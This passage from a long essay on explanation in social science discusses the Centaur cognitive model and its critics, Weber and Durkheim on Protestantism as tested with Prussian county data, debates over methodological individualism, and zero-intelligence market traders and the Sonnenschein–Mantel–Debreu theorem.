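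Predicting a particular person is harder than predicting people in general. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) used about 265,000 decisions by 601 people, most of whom had done several tasks, including choosing between gambles. Further training on these data improved on Centaur's predictions in every setting tested, though usually only slightly.

Some of the criticism that followed would have mattered to Friedman, because it was about failed predictions:

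- *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur was good at predicting a person's next choice from that person's earlier ones but much worse at generating human-like behaviour by itself. It also tested Centaur on a card-sorting task that was not in the training data, where people have to notice that the sorting rule has changed. A specialised model predicted human choices better, and Centaur kept to the old rule far more than people do.
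- Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from those of humans, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.
- Other researchers replaced the description of a task with an instruction to choose option A. Centaur often went on giving the answers that would have been right for the original task. Neuroscience News reported their conclusion that the model does not grasp what instructions are for.

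The last test is particularly damaging because nearly every human participant would choose option A, so a model that predicts otherwise fails as a model of human choices. Some of these failures may come from the 2024 language model that Centaur was built on, and a better one might avoid them.

Other critics would have objected even if every prediction had been right. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur contains no account of how people think and so cannot lead to a theory of thought. They note that no serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall over time, whereas Centaur could learn to predict such a pattern if someone put it in the training data. They also calculate that the model has 7,000 parameters for every choice it learned from. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system that thinks and one that doesn't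 could produce the same answers. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur is only completing stories about people in experiments.

The figure of 7,000 parameters per choice is less alarming than it sounds, because Binz and colleagues left Llama's own parameters unchanged and trained additional ones amounting to 0.15 per cent of Llama's total, or about ten per choice. The point about memory is stronger, but it applies to how such models are built. Once trained, Centaur makes definite predictions that can turn out to be wrong, as the card-sorting task showed.

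Binz and colleagues had already softened their claims a little before most of these criticisms appeared. Orr and colleagues note that an early version of the paper presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, while the published version describes a unified theory as the next step. Binz told BBC Science Focus that the aim was to understand human cognition and that building models was one way to do so. For *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Live Science asked the team about the criticism concerning instructions, but the team did not respond before publication.

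### Would Friedman have accepted Centaur?

Friedman judged a hypothesis only by how well it predicts, so he could not have rejected Centaur for failing to explain how people think. In his example of leaves that grow as if they were seeking sunlight, he considered it irrelevant that leaves do not think. By his test, Centaur is a better hypothesis than prospect theory for most of the experiments on which researchers have compared them, and a worse one wherever it fails to predict what people do.

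His other criteria are harder to apply. Centaur is fruitful in one respect, because it covers a far wider area than any theory of gambles. It might even count as simple in his sense, since it needs only a description of the experiment, and perhaps the person's earlier choices, to make a prediction. But he also wanted a theory to explain much by little, and nobody can tell from Centaur's parameters which few circumstances its predictions depend on.

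This matters when economists want to predict behaviour in a new situation. Someone using prospect theory can work out how customers will respond to an insurance policy that pays only 99 claims in 100, even if nobody has ever sold one, and can see that the answer depends on how people weight a 1 per cent chance. Centaur will also produce an answer, but its users cannot tell from the model itself whether the new policy resembles anything it has learned, so researchers have to find out where it works one experiment at a time.

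Centaur may be more useful as a measure of what a theory has missed. Binz and colleagues used it this way on an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. They used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a possible rule behind the choices, which was that people pick the product with more favourable ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. This rule fitted the choices better than the theories in the original study, but its error on a standard measure was 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur.

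The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted but the rule did not. People had picked the product with fewer favourable ratings because a more reliable expert preferred it. The researchers therefore changed the rule to allow for people weighing the number of ratings against the reliability of the experts. This lowered the rule's score to 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's.

*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) automated much of this work. AI agents developed theories from 50 experiments, each with 25 participants simulated by Centaur. The researchers then tested the theories in ten experiments with real people, and some worked for them too. If Centaur makes a mistake that people don't, a theory built this way may contain the same mistake, which only the experiments on people would reveal.

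In that experiment, the revised rule for choosing products predicts as well as Centaur and also gives a reason for each choice. Weber could have understood why a shopper trusts one good expert over two poor ones.

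## Protestantism, prosperity and suicide: motives or social facts

Weber's most famous work, *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05), depends on the same kind of understanding. It traces modern capitalism partly to what Protestants believed about work and salvation. Émile Durkheim had already compared Protestants and Catholics in *Suicide* (1897). He attributed the higher suicide rate among Protestants to the looser ties within their communities, and denied that the cause lay in individual states of mind.

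So two founders of sociology explained the effects of Protestantism in opposite ways. Economists have since tested both explanations using records from the same Prussian counties.

### A duty to work and a loose community

Weber started from figures for Baden, in south-west Germany, where Protestants earned more than Catholics and were more likely to attend technical schools. A later researcher found faults in these figures, but the difference did not disappear. In *Was Weber Wrong?*, Becker and Woessmann (2009) summarise Weber's explanation. Luther's Bible gave the German word *Beruf* its modern sense of a calling, an occupation that is also a task set by God. The Catholic ideal had been the monk who rose above worldly life, whereas a Protestant could please God by doing an ordinary job well.

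Weber thought Calvinists took this furthest because they believed God had already decided whom to save. They couldn't change the decision, but they came to see success at work as a sign that they were among the chosen. This gave them a reason to work hard and to save what they earned instead of enjoying it. Weber thought capitalism no longer needed such beliefs once it was established.

Durkheim, by contrast, followed his own rule of looking for causes among earlier social facts. Both churches condemned suicide, so he did not think their teaching about it could explain the difference. He gave more weight to Protestants' greater freedom to interpret the Bible for themselves. They shared fewer beliefs and practices, so their church did less to hold them together.

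Durkheim was also struck by how steady suicide rates were. A region of a million people might have about 150 suicides every year, even though different people die each time. He concluded that the rate is a property of the society and that the troubles of particular people cannot explain it.

### Down, across and up

The American sociologist James Coleman drew a diagram, often called Coleman's boat because of its shape, of what a complete explanation in terms of individuals needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to Weber's argument roughly as follows.

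| | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Society | Protestant teaching spreads | Capitalism develops |
| Individuals | Believers come to see work as a duty to God | They work harder, save more and invest |

A statistician who finds that Protestant regions are richer has connected the two boxes in the top row. Weber instead went down from religious teaching to what believers wanted, across to what they did, and up to the effect on the whole economy. Social scientists call a chain of actions and interactions like this a mechanism.

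The step up is the hardest, and Coleman thought Weber had largely passed over it. Suppose one weaver starts working a fifth longer. He sells a fifth more cloth and earns a fifth more. But if every weaver in the region does the same, there will be a fifth more cloth to sell, and the price may fall by a sixth. They would then all earn what they did before.

Even if the weavers get richer, a region of hard-working people who own their looms isn't capitalist, because capitalism also needs people who will work for wages, others who will lend, and courts that enforce contracts. Thrift alone produces none of these. Becker and Woessmann note that critics have also pointed out that most capitalist institutions are older than the Reformation.

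In Durkheim's case, moving from individuals to the social fact is trivial, because a suicide rate is just the number of suicides divided by the population. It is harder to explain how a loose community leads a person to no longer want to live, and Durkheim's rule gave him little reason to study this.

### Schools for the sake of the soul

Becker and Woessmann proposed a different route from Protestantism to prosperity. Luther wanted everyone to read the Bible, so he demanded that every town have a school for boys and one for girls. People who had learned to read for religious reasons could use the skill at work. Luther had no economic purpose, so the prosperity would be an unintended result of his demand, like Hayek's footpath.

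They tested this on 452 Prussian counties, mainly using the 1871 census, the first in Prussia to record literacy. In a simple comparison, literacy was 8 percentage points higher in all-Protestant counties than in all-Catholic ones. But this comparison could be misleading if, for example, backward places had been quicker to turn Protestant.

Becker and Woessmann therefore used the fact that Protestantism spread in rough circles around Wittenberg, the town where Luther taught. Counties nearer to Wittenberg were more Protestant, but before the Reformation they were no more likely to contain a university, a school or an important trading city. The researchers could use distance, then, to isolate differences in religion that earlier wealth or learning had probably not caused. This method gave much larger differences.

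| | All-Protestant county compared with an all-Catholic one | Difference expected from literacy alone |
|---|---|---|
| People who could read and write | 18.9 percentage points more | |
| Income tax per person | 0.59 marks more | 0.46 marks more |
| Workers outside farming | 8.2 percentage points more | 9.3 percentage points more |

The average county paid about 2 marks per person in income tax, so a gap of 0.59 marks is large. Literacy accounts for nearly four fifths of that gap, and for more than the whole gap in work outside farming, which leaves little for a work ethic to explain.

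The evidence is less conclusive than the table suggests. Becker and Woessmann had no variable comparable to distance to Wittenberg for isolating the effect of literacy, and some counties may have been literate because they were prosperous. They argued from other studies that this problem is probably small, but the margin of error is wide enough to allow a substantial effect of something besides literacy. Protestants may also have stayed at school because of their work ethic. *Was Weber Wrong?*, a comment with the same title as the paper, points out that it remains unclear whether Protestants had a distinct ethic.

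Conclusions about people drawn from figures about places can also be wrong, a mistake statisticians call the ecological fallacy. If Protestant counties are richer, all the extra income could in principle belong to the Catholics who live there. Becker and Woessmann could rule this out for literacy, because the census counted literate Protestants and Catholics separately within each county. They had no such figures for income, but in a 1997 survey of individual Germans, Protestants had 0.8 years more education than Catholics, and their higher incomes disappeared once the researchers allowed for the difference in education.

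### Six centuries of German cities

If Protestantism made people more productive in general, it should have helped cities long before 1871. Cantoni (2013), in *The Economic Effects of the Protestant Reformation*, followed 272 cities in the German lands from 1300 to 1900. From 1555 princes had the right to impose their religion on their subjects, so most people's religion depended on their prince's choice rather than on how enterprising they were. Few records of income go back that far, so Cantoni used population instead, reasoning that productive cities attract people from the countryside.

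After the Reformation, Protestant cities grew on average only about 2 per cent larger relative to Catholic ones, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. At the top of the margin of error, they might have been 22 to 49 per cent larger. By comparison, other researchers had found that being an Atlantic port roughly doubled or tripled a city's size. Weber wrote mostly about Calvinists, whereas most German Protestants were Lutherans, so Cantoni also looked separately at 21 Calvinist cities and found no clear advantage there either.

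The two studies can both be right. Most of the Prussian counties were rural, while Cantoni notes that literacy was fairly high even in Catholic cities before 1800. Reading was probably also worth more in the industrial economy of the late nineteenth century than earlier. If so, Protestantism increased prosperity only where Catholics could not already read and jobs rewarded reading.

This matters for policy. Suppose a Prussian minister in 1871 wanted to make a poor Catholic county richer. If a work ethic explained the gap, new schools would do little unless they changed what people believed about work. They would help if literacy explained it, even if everyone remained Catholic. The correlation between religion and income is the same in both cases, so the minister couldn't use it to decide whether to build schools.

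### Durkheim's cause without Durkheim's rule

Becker and Woessmann (2015) tested Durkheim's claim in the same 452 counties in *Social Cohesion, Religious Beliefs, and the Effect of Protestantism on Suicide*. They used suicide records from 1816 to 1821 and from 1869 to 1871, and again relied on the distance to Wittenberg. They found that Protestantism substantially raised the suicide rate.

Durkheim attributed Protestants' higher suicide rate to their weaker ties to their religious community. But differences in belief about God and the afterlife could have had the same effect. An earlier paper, Becker and Woessmann's *Knocking on Heaven's Door?* (2011), considered two such differences. Catholics thought their own deeds could influence God's grace, and they were supposed to confess their sins, which someone who has died by suicide can't do. The correlation between Protestantism and suicide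 fits either explanation, so it could not show that Durkheim was right to dismiss religious doctrine.

To separate the effect of community from that of doctrine, Becker and Woessmann used historical data on church attendance, which give some idea of how close-knit a community was, and modern data on suicide. The results suggest that community mattered more.

This supports the cause Durkheim proposed but not his rule about where to look for causes. Becker and Woessmann treat suicide as an individual decision and a close community as one influence on it. They therefore connect the community to individual decisions, a step Durkheim had neglected. They also had to consider what Protestants and Catholics believed before they could conclude that these beliefs mattered less.

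### Why individualists want the mechanism

The philosopher J. W. N. Watkins called explanations that stop at a connection between social facts "half-way" explanations. He contrasted them with "rock-bottom" explanations, which show how the outcome resulted from the beliefs, dispositions and relationships of individuals. By this standard, saying that Prussian counties were richer because they were Protestant is a half-way explanation. Explaining why parents sent their children to school, and how those children later earned more, would get much closer to rock bottom.

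Watkins's own argument for preferring rock-bottom explanations was weaker than the example. In *Methodological Individualism*, Ylikoski (2017) quotes him offering a choice between human beings as the only moving agents in history and superhuman agents at work behind them. Durkheim needs neither, since a congregation whose members seldom meet is not a superhuman agent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Heath reports a further objection by the sociologist Lars Udehn. Even if we can always explain social facts through individuals, we needn't always do so, because half-way knowledge may be enough for our purposes.

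Jon Elster made a better case, because he showed what can go wrong when social scientists leave individuals out. He thought to explain something is to show "the nuts and bolts, the cogs and wheels" that produce it. His main target was functional explanation, which explains an institution by its useful effects. Some Marxists, for example, argued that capitalists keep a "reserve army" of unemployed people because it holds wages down. Elster objected that such explanations "postulate a purpose without a purposive actor".

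Suppose there are 1,000 similar firms, and each could make another £10 a week by hiring one more worker. Each hire raises wages slightly everywhere, which costs the firms £50 a week in total. The hiring firm bears only a thousandth of that cost, or 5p, so it goes ahead. If every firm hires, each gains £10 and loses £50. They would all be better off if none hired, but no firm has a reason to hold back, so although unemployment may well benefit employers as a group, that does not explain why it exists.

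The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that a functional explanation can be correct before anyone has worked out the details. Employers might have agreed to hire fewer people, or a process like natural selection might have favoured arrangements that suited them. This is a fair defence of functional explanation as a first guess. But an agreement would leave traces, such as meetings and penalties for firms that broke it, and a researcher who looked for these would be doing what Elster asked.

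The same question arises about the claim that Protestantism spread because merchants needed a religion that approved of profit. Princes decided the religion of most German territories, and they had to weigh pressure from their cities against the danger of provoking the emperor. A supporter of the claim would have to show that merchants wanted the new religion for this reason and could persuade the princes to adopt it.

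### No Protestant without a church

Methodological holism is the view that some good explanations cite social facts, such as institutions or norms, and do not need replacing with explanations about individuals. One argument for it is that we can't describe individuals without mentioning institutions. Lukes, Bulle and Di Iorio discuss the version that the sociologist Steven Lukes published in 1968 in *Methodological Individualism, Naive Reductionism and Social Facts*. He argued that individualists would have to describe a tribesman without mentioning his tribe, and a teller without mentioning the bank. But nobody can be a bank teller without a bank. Similarly, Weber's Protestants could only be Protestants because there were churches, and nobody could have a calling as a baker where people did not buy bread.

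The argument succeeds against anyone who wants to remove all social words from explanations. Nathalie Bulle and Francesco Di Iorio reply that the classic individualists never wanted to remove them. Weber wrote freely about churches and states and asked only that explanations show how people act within them. In his discussion with Bulle and Di Iorio, Lukes accepted that Weber was not committed to banning such words. Lukes had already come to see the demand for mechanisms as much more defensible than the doctrine he attacked in 1968. But he complained that people who make this demand often work with an abstract rational person who could live anywhere.

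Lukes still defends Durkheim's point that people experience moral norms as something outside them that existed before they were born and limits what they can do. He reads Durkheim's social facts as things that "exist within" individuals "and act upon them", not apart from them. An individualist can agree with this. It describes the step down in Coleman's diagram, a step that explanations based only on self-interest tend to treat too briefly.

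### One church, many congregations

Harold Kincaid's objection concerns general theories. To replace a theory about churches with one about individuals, we would need a description of individuals that fits every church and nothing else. We are unlikely to find one. A Lutheran village whose prince chose its religion and a small Puritan sect whose members all chose to join are both Protestant communities, but their members differ in their beliefs and in their relations with one another. Kincaid made the same point about revolutions, bureaucracies and peer groups. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, because many different sets of individual facts can make up the same social fact.

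Bulle and Di Iorio answer that individualists explain things with typical figures, not by describing particular people in all their variety. Weber's Calvinist businessman stands for many real ones and can fit congregations that differ in most other ways. Lukes told them that he was very sympathetic to this reply. Ylikoski adds that the objection assumes a clear boundary between individual and social properties, which nobody has managed to draw.

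Individualists can also find an answer in the research on Protestantism. If the same social fact can consist of different individual facts, its effects may differ too. Protestantism seems to have been associated with greater prosperity in the Prussian countryside but not in German cities. A researcher who treated "Protestant" as a single cause could not explain this difference.

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit gave a more specific reason to keep social facts in explanations. Suppose unemployment rises and crime rises with it. We could name the people who lost their jobs, became desperate and started stealing. But if those people had kept their jobs, others would have lost theirs, and some of them would have stolen instead. The rise in unemployment therefore made more crime almost inevitable, and we could not learn this just by identifying the people who stole. Similarly, if different people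 had lived in Durkheim's region, the number of suicides would probably still have been about 150 a year.

This is a good objection to explaining a crime rate with a list of names, but individualists can instead explain the rate by what people typically do when they have lost a job and have little money. That explanation applies to whoever loses a job. It is also one of our main reasons for believing that other people would have turned to crime in the thieves' place. And we can use it to predict when the connection between unemployment and crime will weaken, for instance after a government starts paying generous unemployment benefits.

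### Why stop at people?

Holists also ask, as Hodgson does, why explanations should stop at individual people. No one expects a theory of Prussian incomes to mention neurons or molecules, so an explanation is not automatically better because it refers to smaller parts.

Weber's idea of understanding gives us grounds for stopping at individuals. We can see why a Calvinist who was anxious about salvation might look for signs of it in a profitable business. A neuron has no reasons, so explaining the same behaviour by neurons would leave out the Calvinist's reasons, which made the explanation satisfying.

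Ylikoski doubts that this makes explanations through reasons superior to all others. An explanation needs true premises, but these don't have to be self-explanatory. Some important causes of behaviour also work without any reason that the person could give. Heath's example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that step-parents are far more likely than biological parents to kill very young children in their care. Nearly everyone who looks after small children gets angry with them at times, so anger does not explain the difference. Heath suggests that biological parents may find their own children cuter and so restrain themselves slightly more often, without knowing it.

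Ylikoski therefore regards individual action as a convenient stopping point that social scientists may sometimes need to go beyond. This seems right, and Weber still has a good practical reason to begin with what people were trying to do.

Kincaid also pointed out that we often accept explanations without any mechanism. We can say that a window broke because a ball hit it without knowing anything about glass. Daniel Little changed his mind for similar reasons, according to *Methodological Individualism and Methodological Localism* (Little, Bulle and Di Iorio). In the 1980s he thought that claims about social causes should come with microfoundations, meaning an account of how individuals' actions produce the effect. He later decided that researchers only need to be confident that such an account exists. He compares them to engineers, who can use the properties of steel to explain why a bridge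 collapsed without deriving those properties from fundamental physics.

Little's standard is reasonable for connections that have held under many different conditions, as the properties of steel have. It is too weak for the effect of Protestantism on prosperity. Weber, Becker and Woessmann were all confident that some chain of individual actions produced it, but disagreed about which one. An economist who knew only that a mechanism existed could not have advised the minister whether to build schools, and would have had no reason to expect that the gap in the countryside might be missing in the cities.

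## Whether market regularities come from the traders or from the rules

All the explanations of Protestant prosperity depended on a motive, such as a duty to work or to read the Bible, but some market regularities seem to need no particular motive. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker (not the Becker of the Prussian studies) showed that people who choose at random will still, on average, buy less of something when its price rises. Ten years later, other economists began to prove that a market of perfectly rational people can behave in almost any way.

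### Shoppers who choose at random

Suppose that 1,000 shoppers each have £20 a week for tea and coffee, which both cost £2 a packet. Each shopper spends the whole £20 but divides it at random, with every split equally likely. A shopper may buy anything from no tea to ten packets, and the average is five. If the price of tea rises to £4, nobody can afford more than five packets, and the average falls to two and a half, even though no shopper has considered whether tea is worth £4.

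Peck (2006) gives the general formula:

average purchase = average share of the budget × budget ÷ price.

Here the average share is a half. About a quarter of individual shoppers will buy more tea after the price doubles, mostly because they happened to buy very little before. But with 1,000 shoppers these chance differences nearly cancel out, and total sales will almost certainly fall from about 5,000 packets to about 2,500.

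Part of the fall occurs because the higher price of tea makes the shoppers poorer. We can remove this effect by raising everyone's budget to £30, which is just enough to keep buying five packets of each. The shoppers then buy 3.75 packets of tea on average, still fewer than five.

Becker also considered people who try to keep buying what they bought before (Peck, 2004). If their budget is still £20, anyone who used to buy more than five packets of tea must now buy fewer, however strong the habit.

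On average, the random shoppers buy exactly what one rational person would buy by always spending half the budget on each drink. An economist who saw only the shop's total sales could describe them perfectly with this imaginary customer, a simple case of the representative agent that economists use to study inflation.

Becker concluded that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". Sundstrom (2014) warns against reading too much into this. Becker's market is rational in the sense that people buy less when the price goes up. That doesn't make it efficient, because in his model a shopper who hates tea buys as much of it, on average, as one who loves it.

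The economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had not really eliminated rationality, because Becker still assumed that buyers accept the prices they face (Langlois 2009, *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*). A model of random shoppers can show what happens after tea goes up to £4, but not why it goes up. If tea runs short at £2, somebody has to notice the empty shelves and ask for or offer a higher price. Becker and Kirzner debated this in print, but Becker's model could not settle it because nobody in the model sets a price. A better answer required a model in which random traders set their own prices.

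### One line of code

Experiments with people had already suggested that prices depend on the rules of trading. In 1948 Edward Chamberlin reported an experiment in which buyers and sellers met at random and haggled in pairs. Prices fluctuated, and the traders missed many of the gains they could have made. In an experiment published in 1962, Vernon Smith changed the rules so that everyone could see every offer and sale. Prices soon settled close to the level predicted from supply and demand.

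Smith used a continuous double auction, in which any buyer can make a bid and any seller can name an asking price at any time. When the highest bid meets or exceeds the lowest asking price, those two traders make a deal at whichever price came first.

*Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) illustrates what such a market has to achieve with an example in which five buyers and five sellers each want to trade one item.

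| Most the buyer would pay | Least the seller would accept | Gain if these two trade |
|---|---|---|
| £10 | £1 | £9 |
| £8 | £3 | £5 |
| £6 | £5 | £1 |
| £4 | £7 | None possible |
| £2 | £9 | None possible |

At any price between £5 and £6, three buyers and three sellers want to trade, and together they gain £15, the most the group can gain. If instead the £10 buyer meets the £9 seller, the £8 buyer meets the £7 seller, and so on down to the £2 buyer and the £1 seller, all five pairs can trade without anyone losing. The total gain is then only £5, so economists would call this market 33 per cent efficient.

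Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder found out almost by accident how little intelligence traders need to do better than this. After the 1987 stock market crash, which many people blamed on computer trading, Sunder taught a course on trading programs at Carnegie Mellon University. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalls that his students wanted their programs to compete against one of his. He and Gode wrote a strategy in a single line of code. Each seller asked for a random amount between the item's cost and $200, and each buyer bid a random amount between zero and the item's value to that buyer. These programs had no memory and were not written to increase their profit.

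Six of the programs bought and six sold, in a market where theory predicted a price between $82 and $86. The programs' prices varied more than the students' had, but moved towards the predicted range. Both groups achieved about 99 per cent of the possible gains. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a mistake in their software, and none of the bugs they found changed the result.

The version they published in 1993 compared people and programs in five markets with different supply and demand. They also tried programs that could bid anything from 1 to 200, even at a loss. Ladley's *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (2012) reports that these unconstrained traders achieved at most 90 per cent of the possible gains and that their prices did not settle.

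### How the rules help

A buyer who bids at random but cannot bid at a loss will tend to bid more for an item that is worth more to them. If one buyer bids anything up to £10 and another anything up to £2, the first will bid higher nine times out of ten. Because the auction gives priority to the highest bid, the item usually goes to the buyer who values it more, even though neither is trying to win.

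We can calculate how much this rule achieves in a simple case. A seller has one item that cost nothing. One person values it at £100, and each member of a very large crowd values it at less.

| Value to each person in the crowd | Average gain if the seller draws lots | Average gain if the highest random bid wins |
|---|---|---|
| £20 | £20 | £84 |
| £50 | £50 | £75 |
| £80 | £80 | £84 |

In the middle row, the crowd's highest bid is almost certain to be very close to £50. The person who values the item at £100 bids above £50 half the time, so the average gain is half of £100 plus half of £50, or £75. The crowd wins less often if it values the item less, and less is lost when it wins if it values the item more. The average gain therefore never falls below 75 per cent of the maximum, whereas drawing lots could waste nearly all of the maximum gain.

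Sunder calculates that letting sellers name prices too raises this minimum to 81 per cent, if traders can keep trying. Suppose a seller with no costs asks for a random amount up to £1, and a buyer who values the item at £1 bids a random amount up to £1. The bid will be lower than the asking price half the time, but with enough attempts the two will make a deal.

The strongest evidence that rules matter comes from price ceilings. Textbook theory predicts that a ceiling above the market price will have no effect, since nobody would charge that much anyway. In experiments with people, such ceilings did affect trading, and researchers thought traders were changing their strategies in response. Gode and Sunder repeated the experiments in 2004 with random traders, and Ladley reports that five of the seven effects appeared again. Random traders have no strategy to change, but a ceiling still blocks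 their highest offers. In this case, the model with less realistic traders predicted the results better than textbook theory did.

### What the random traders still needed

Gode and Sunder called the ban on losses a budget constraint and treated it as part of the market's discipline. In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat show that both descriptions are wrong. Someone who values a book at £10 may bring £50 to the auction. The auctioneer has good reason to refuse a bid of £60, which the buyer can't pay, but has no reason to refuse a bid of £30 and can't know that it would be a mistake. Only the buyer can avoid that mistake, so what separated the successful programs from the unsuccessful ones was a rule about sensible behaviour that Gode and Sunder had built into the traders.

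This criticism is correct, and *An 'Inverse' Experimental Framework to Estimate Market Efficiency* (2026) still makes the mistake of describing the random traders as subject only to budget constraints. But refusing to lose money is much easier than making as much as possible. Tubaro places it between maximisation and a complete lack of intelligence, and notes that the nineteenth-century engineer Jules Dupuit had already described buyers who never pay more than a thing is worth to them but don't seek the best possible deal.

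Avoiding losses is also not enough under every set of rules. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* found that it no longer made the market efficient when random traders could not keep drawing new prices. The study also found that learning then made a large difference, whereas it had been slightly harmful with repeated draws.

Gjerstad and Shachat also object that prices in the random market don't really converge. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices, a measure of how widely they vary, was 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. Random traders' prices get closer together during a day only because the buyers willing to pay the most and the sellers willing to accept the least trade early and leave. When everyone returns the next day, prices are as scattered as before, whereas people remember the previous day's price. For a program that used a simple method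 to learn which offers others would accept, the standard deviation was 1.74.

Sometimes even the average price is wrong. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, found that random traders come close to the predicted price when supply and demand are roughly symmetrical, as they were in Gode and Sunder's markets, but can end up far from it when they aren't. *Fools Rush In* (2019) gives the example of a flat supply curve, where there are more than enough sellers and each has a cost of £50. Competition should push the price down to £50, but random sellers never ask for less than that and often ask for more, so the average price has to be higher. Human sellers who have sold nothing at £70 will try £60, whereas random sellers don't respond to a failure to sell.

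This market can be fully efficient even when buyers pay far too much, because all the right buyers and sellers may still end up trading. Cliff and Bruten got much closer to human prices by making their trading programs only a little more intelligent. The programs adjusted their target profit margins in response to what other traders offered and accepted.

Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005), in *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets*, tested a model of random orders outside the laboratory, on data from the London Stock Exchange. According to Ladley, the model explained 96 per cent of the variation in the gap between the best buying and selling prices. However, the researchers estimated from the data how often traders placed and cancelled orders. The model can therefore show what the exchange's rules produce from a given flow of orders, but not why traders send more orders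 on some days than on others.

### Rational people in a disorderly market

Although irrational people can produce orderly markets, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the early 1970s that rational people do not necessarily do so.

Let *p* be a list of the prices of *n* goods, and let *z*(*p*) list the excess demand for each good, meaning the amount people want at those prices minus the amount there is. If everyone is rational and has ordinary tastes, *z* has three properties:

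- It is continuous, so a tiny change in prices causes only a tiny change in excess demand.
- *z*(*λp*) = *z*(*p*) for any positive number *λ*. If all prices double, people's incomes from selling things double too, and nobody wants to trade differently.
- *p*₁*z*₁ + … + *pₙzₙ* = 0, which economists call Walras's law. People can spend only what they get from selling, so the value of everything they want to buy equals the value of everything they want to sell.

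By the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem, these are the only properties that rationality guarantees for the market as a whole. For any function with all three, there is an imaginary economy of *n* rational people whose excess demand is exactly that function, as long as no price is too close to zero.

This is surprising because a rational individual's demand is much more restricted. Chiappori and Ekeland's *Individual Excess Demands* lists further restrictions, called the Slutsky conditions. One is that a buyer will not want more of a good when its price rises and the buyer receives just enough money to make up for the increase. The total demand of many people can break this rule, because a price change also moves income between people with different tastes. When the price of tea rises, tea growers get richer and may keep more of their tea to drink, so a higher price can make a shortage worse.

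In *Market Excess Demand Functions*, Sonnenschein (1972) proved that over some range of prices, the excess demand for a good can follow any polynomial in its price (any sum of multiples of powers of the price). For example, suppose tea costs *p* pounds when everything else costs £1, and excess demand for tea, in thousands of packets, is −(*p* − 1)(*p* − 2)(*p* − 3).

| Price of tea | Packets people want beyond what there is |
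|---|---|
| £0.50 | 1,875 |
| £1.00 | 0 |
| £1.50 | −375 |
| £2.00 | 0 |
| £2.50 | 375 |
| £3.00 | 0 |
| £3.50 | −1,875 |

The supply of tea equals demand at £1, £2 and £3. If prices rise when there is a shortage and fall when there is a surplus, a price that starts at £1.50 will end up at £1, while one that starts at £2.50 will end up at £3. If the price is £1 and a new fashion makes people want 300 more packets at every price, the price rises to £1.21. If they want 400 more instead, it rises to £3.16, because there is no longer any lower price at which supply equals demand. An economist who knew only that everyone was rational could not have predicted either figure.

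The theorem does not affect the proof that at least one set of prices will balance every market. Debreu's *Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium* gives conditions on excess demand that are enough for this, and they do not require it to slope downwards. But the theorem removes any general guarantee that there is only one such set of prices or that the market will find it.

Becker's random shoppers would produce a more orderly market. Suppose there are equal numbers of tea growers, each with ten packets of tea, and other people, each with £10 worth of other goods. If they all divide their budgets at random between tea and other goods, then on average each grower keeps five packets and sells five, whatever the price, and each of the others spends £5 on tea. Supply therefore equals demand only at £1 a packet, and any higher price leaves tea unsold. According to Tubaro, Sunder concludes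 from the theorem and his own experiments that individual rationality may be neither necessary nor sufficient for orderly markets.

### Order from differences in income

One reply to the theorem is that it shows only what is possible. A mathematician can produce a strange market by choosing everyone's tastes and possessions freely, but real people may not have the ones this requires. This is fair, but it means that economists who want to show that markets are orderly need facts about the population as well as the assumption that people are rational.

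The German economist Werner Hildenbrand looked for such facts. When the price of a good rises, rational people have a reason to switch to something else, but they also become poorer, which can lead them to buy more of the good. If potatoes become more expensive, a family that can no longer afford meat may eat more potatoes. In *On the "Law of Demand"* (1983), Hildenbrand showed that these cases can cancel out across the market if people with the same income have the same demand and incomes are suitably spread.

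If a family buys *x* kilos of potatoes, a rise of a penny a kilo makes it about *x* pence poorer. This loss reduces its purchases by *x* times the amount an extra penny of income would add, which is half the rate at which *x*² rises with income. Suppose that families with no income buy no potatoes, middling families buy 10 kilos and rich families buy 6. As income rises, *x*² goes from 0 to 100 and then down to 36. Between middling and rich, becoming poorer makes families buy more potatoes. But if families are spread evenly from no income to the highest, the changes in *x*² add up to 36. This total can't be negative, because *x*² starts at zero and a square is never below zero. So becoming poorer reduces potato purchases overall, and the market demand curve slopes down.

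The same result holds if there are fewer people at each higher income. But real incomes don't follow this pattern, since more people have middling incomes than very low ones. Hildenbrand therefore turned to surveys of household spending, and reported in *Market Demand* (1994) that purchases generally differ more between households as income rises. This spending pattern has a similar effect on market demand, and researchers can check for it without assuming that anyone is rational.

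This is the best reply to the theorem, because it replaces an assumption with a measurement. It works for shoppers whose incomes stay the same when prices change, but it doesn't fully cover the tea growers, whose income depends on the price of tea.

### If everyone takes the price as given, who sets it?

General equilibrium theory, which describes how all markets balance at once, starts from individuals with tastes and possessions and works out what they will buy and sell. It therefore looks like a very pure example of methodological individualism, and according to Hodgson, the sociologist Lars Udehn cites it as an explanation in terms of individuals alone. But Kenneth Arrow, who helped to create the modern theory, argued in *Methodological Individualism and Social Knowledge* (1994) that it contains social elements even if we accept all its usual assumptions.

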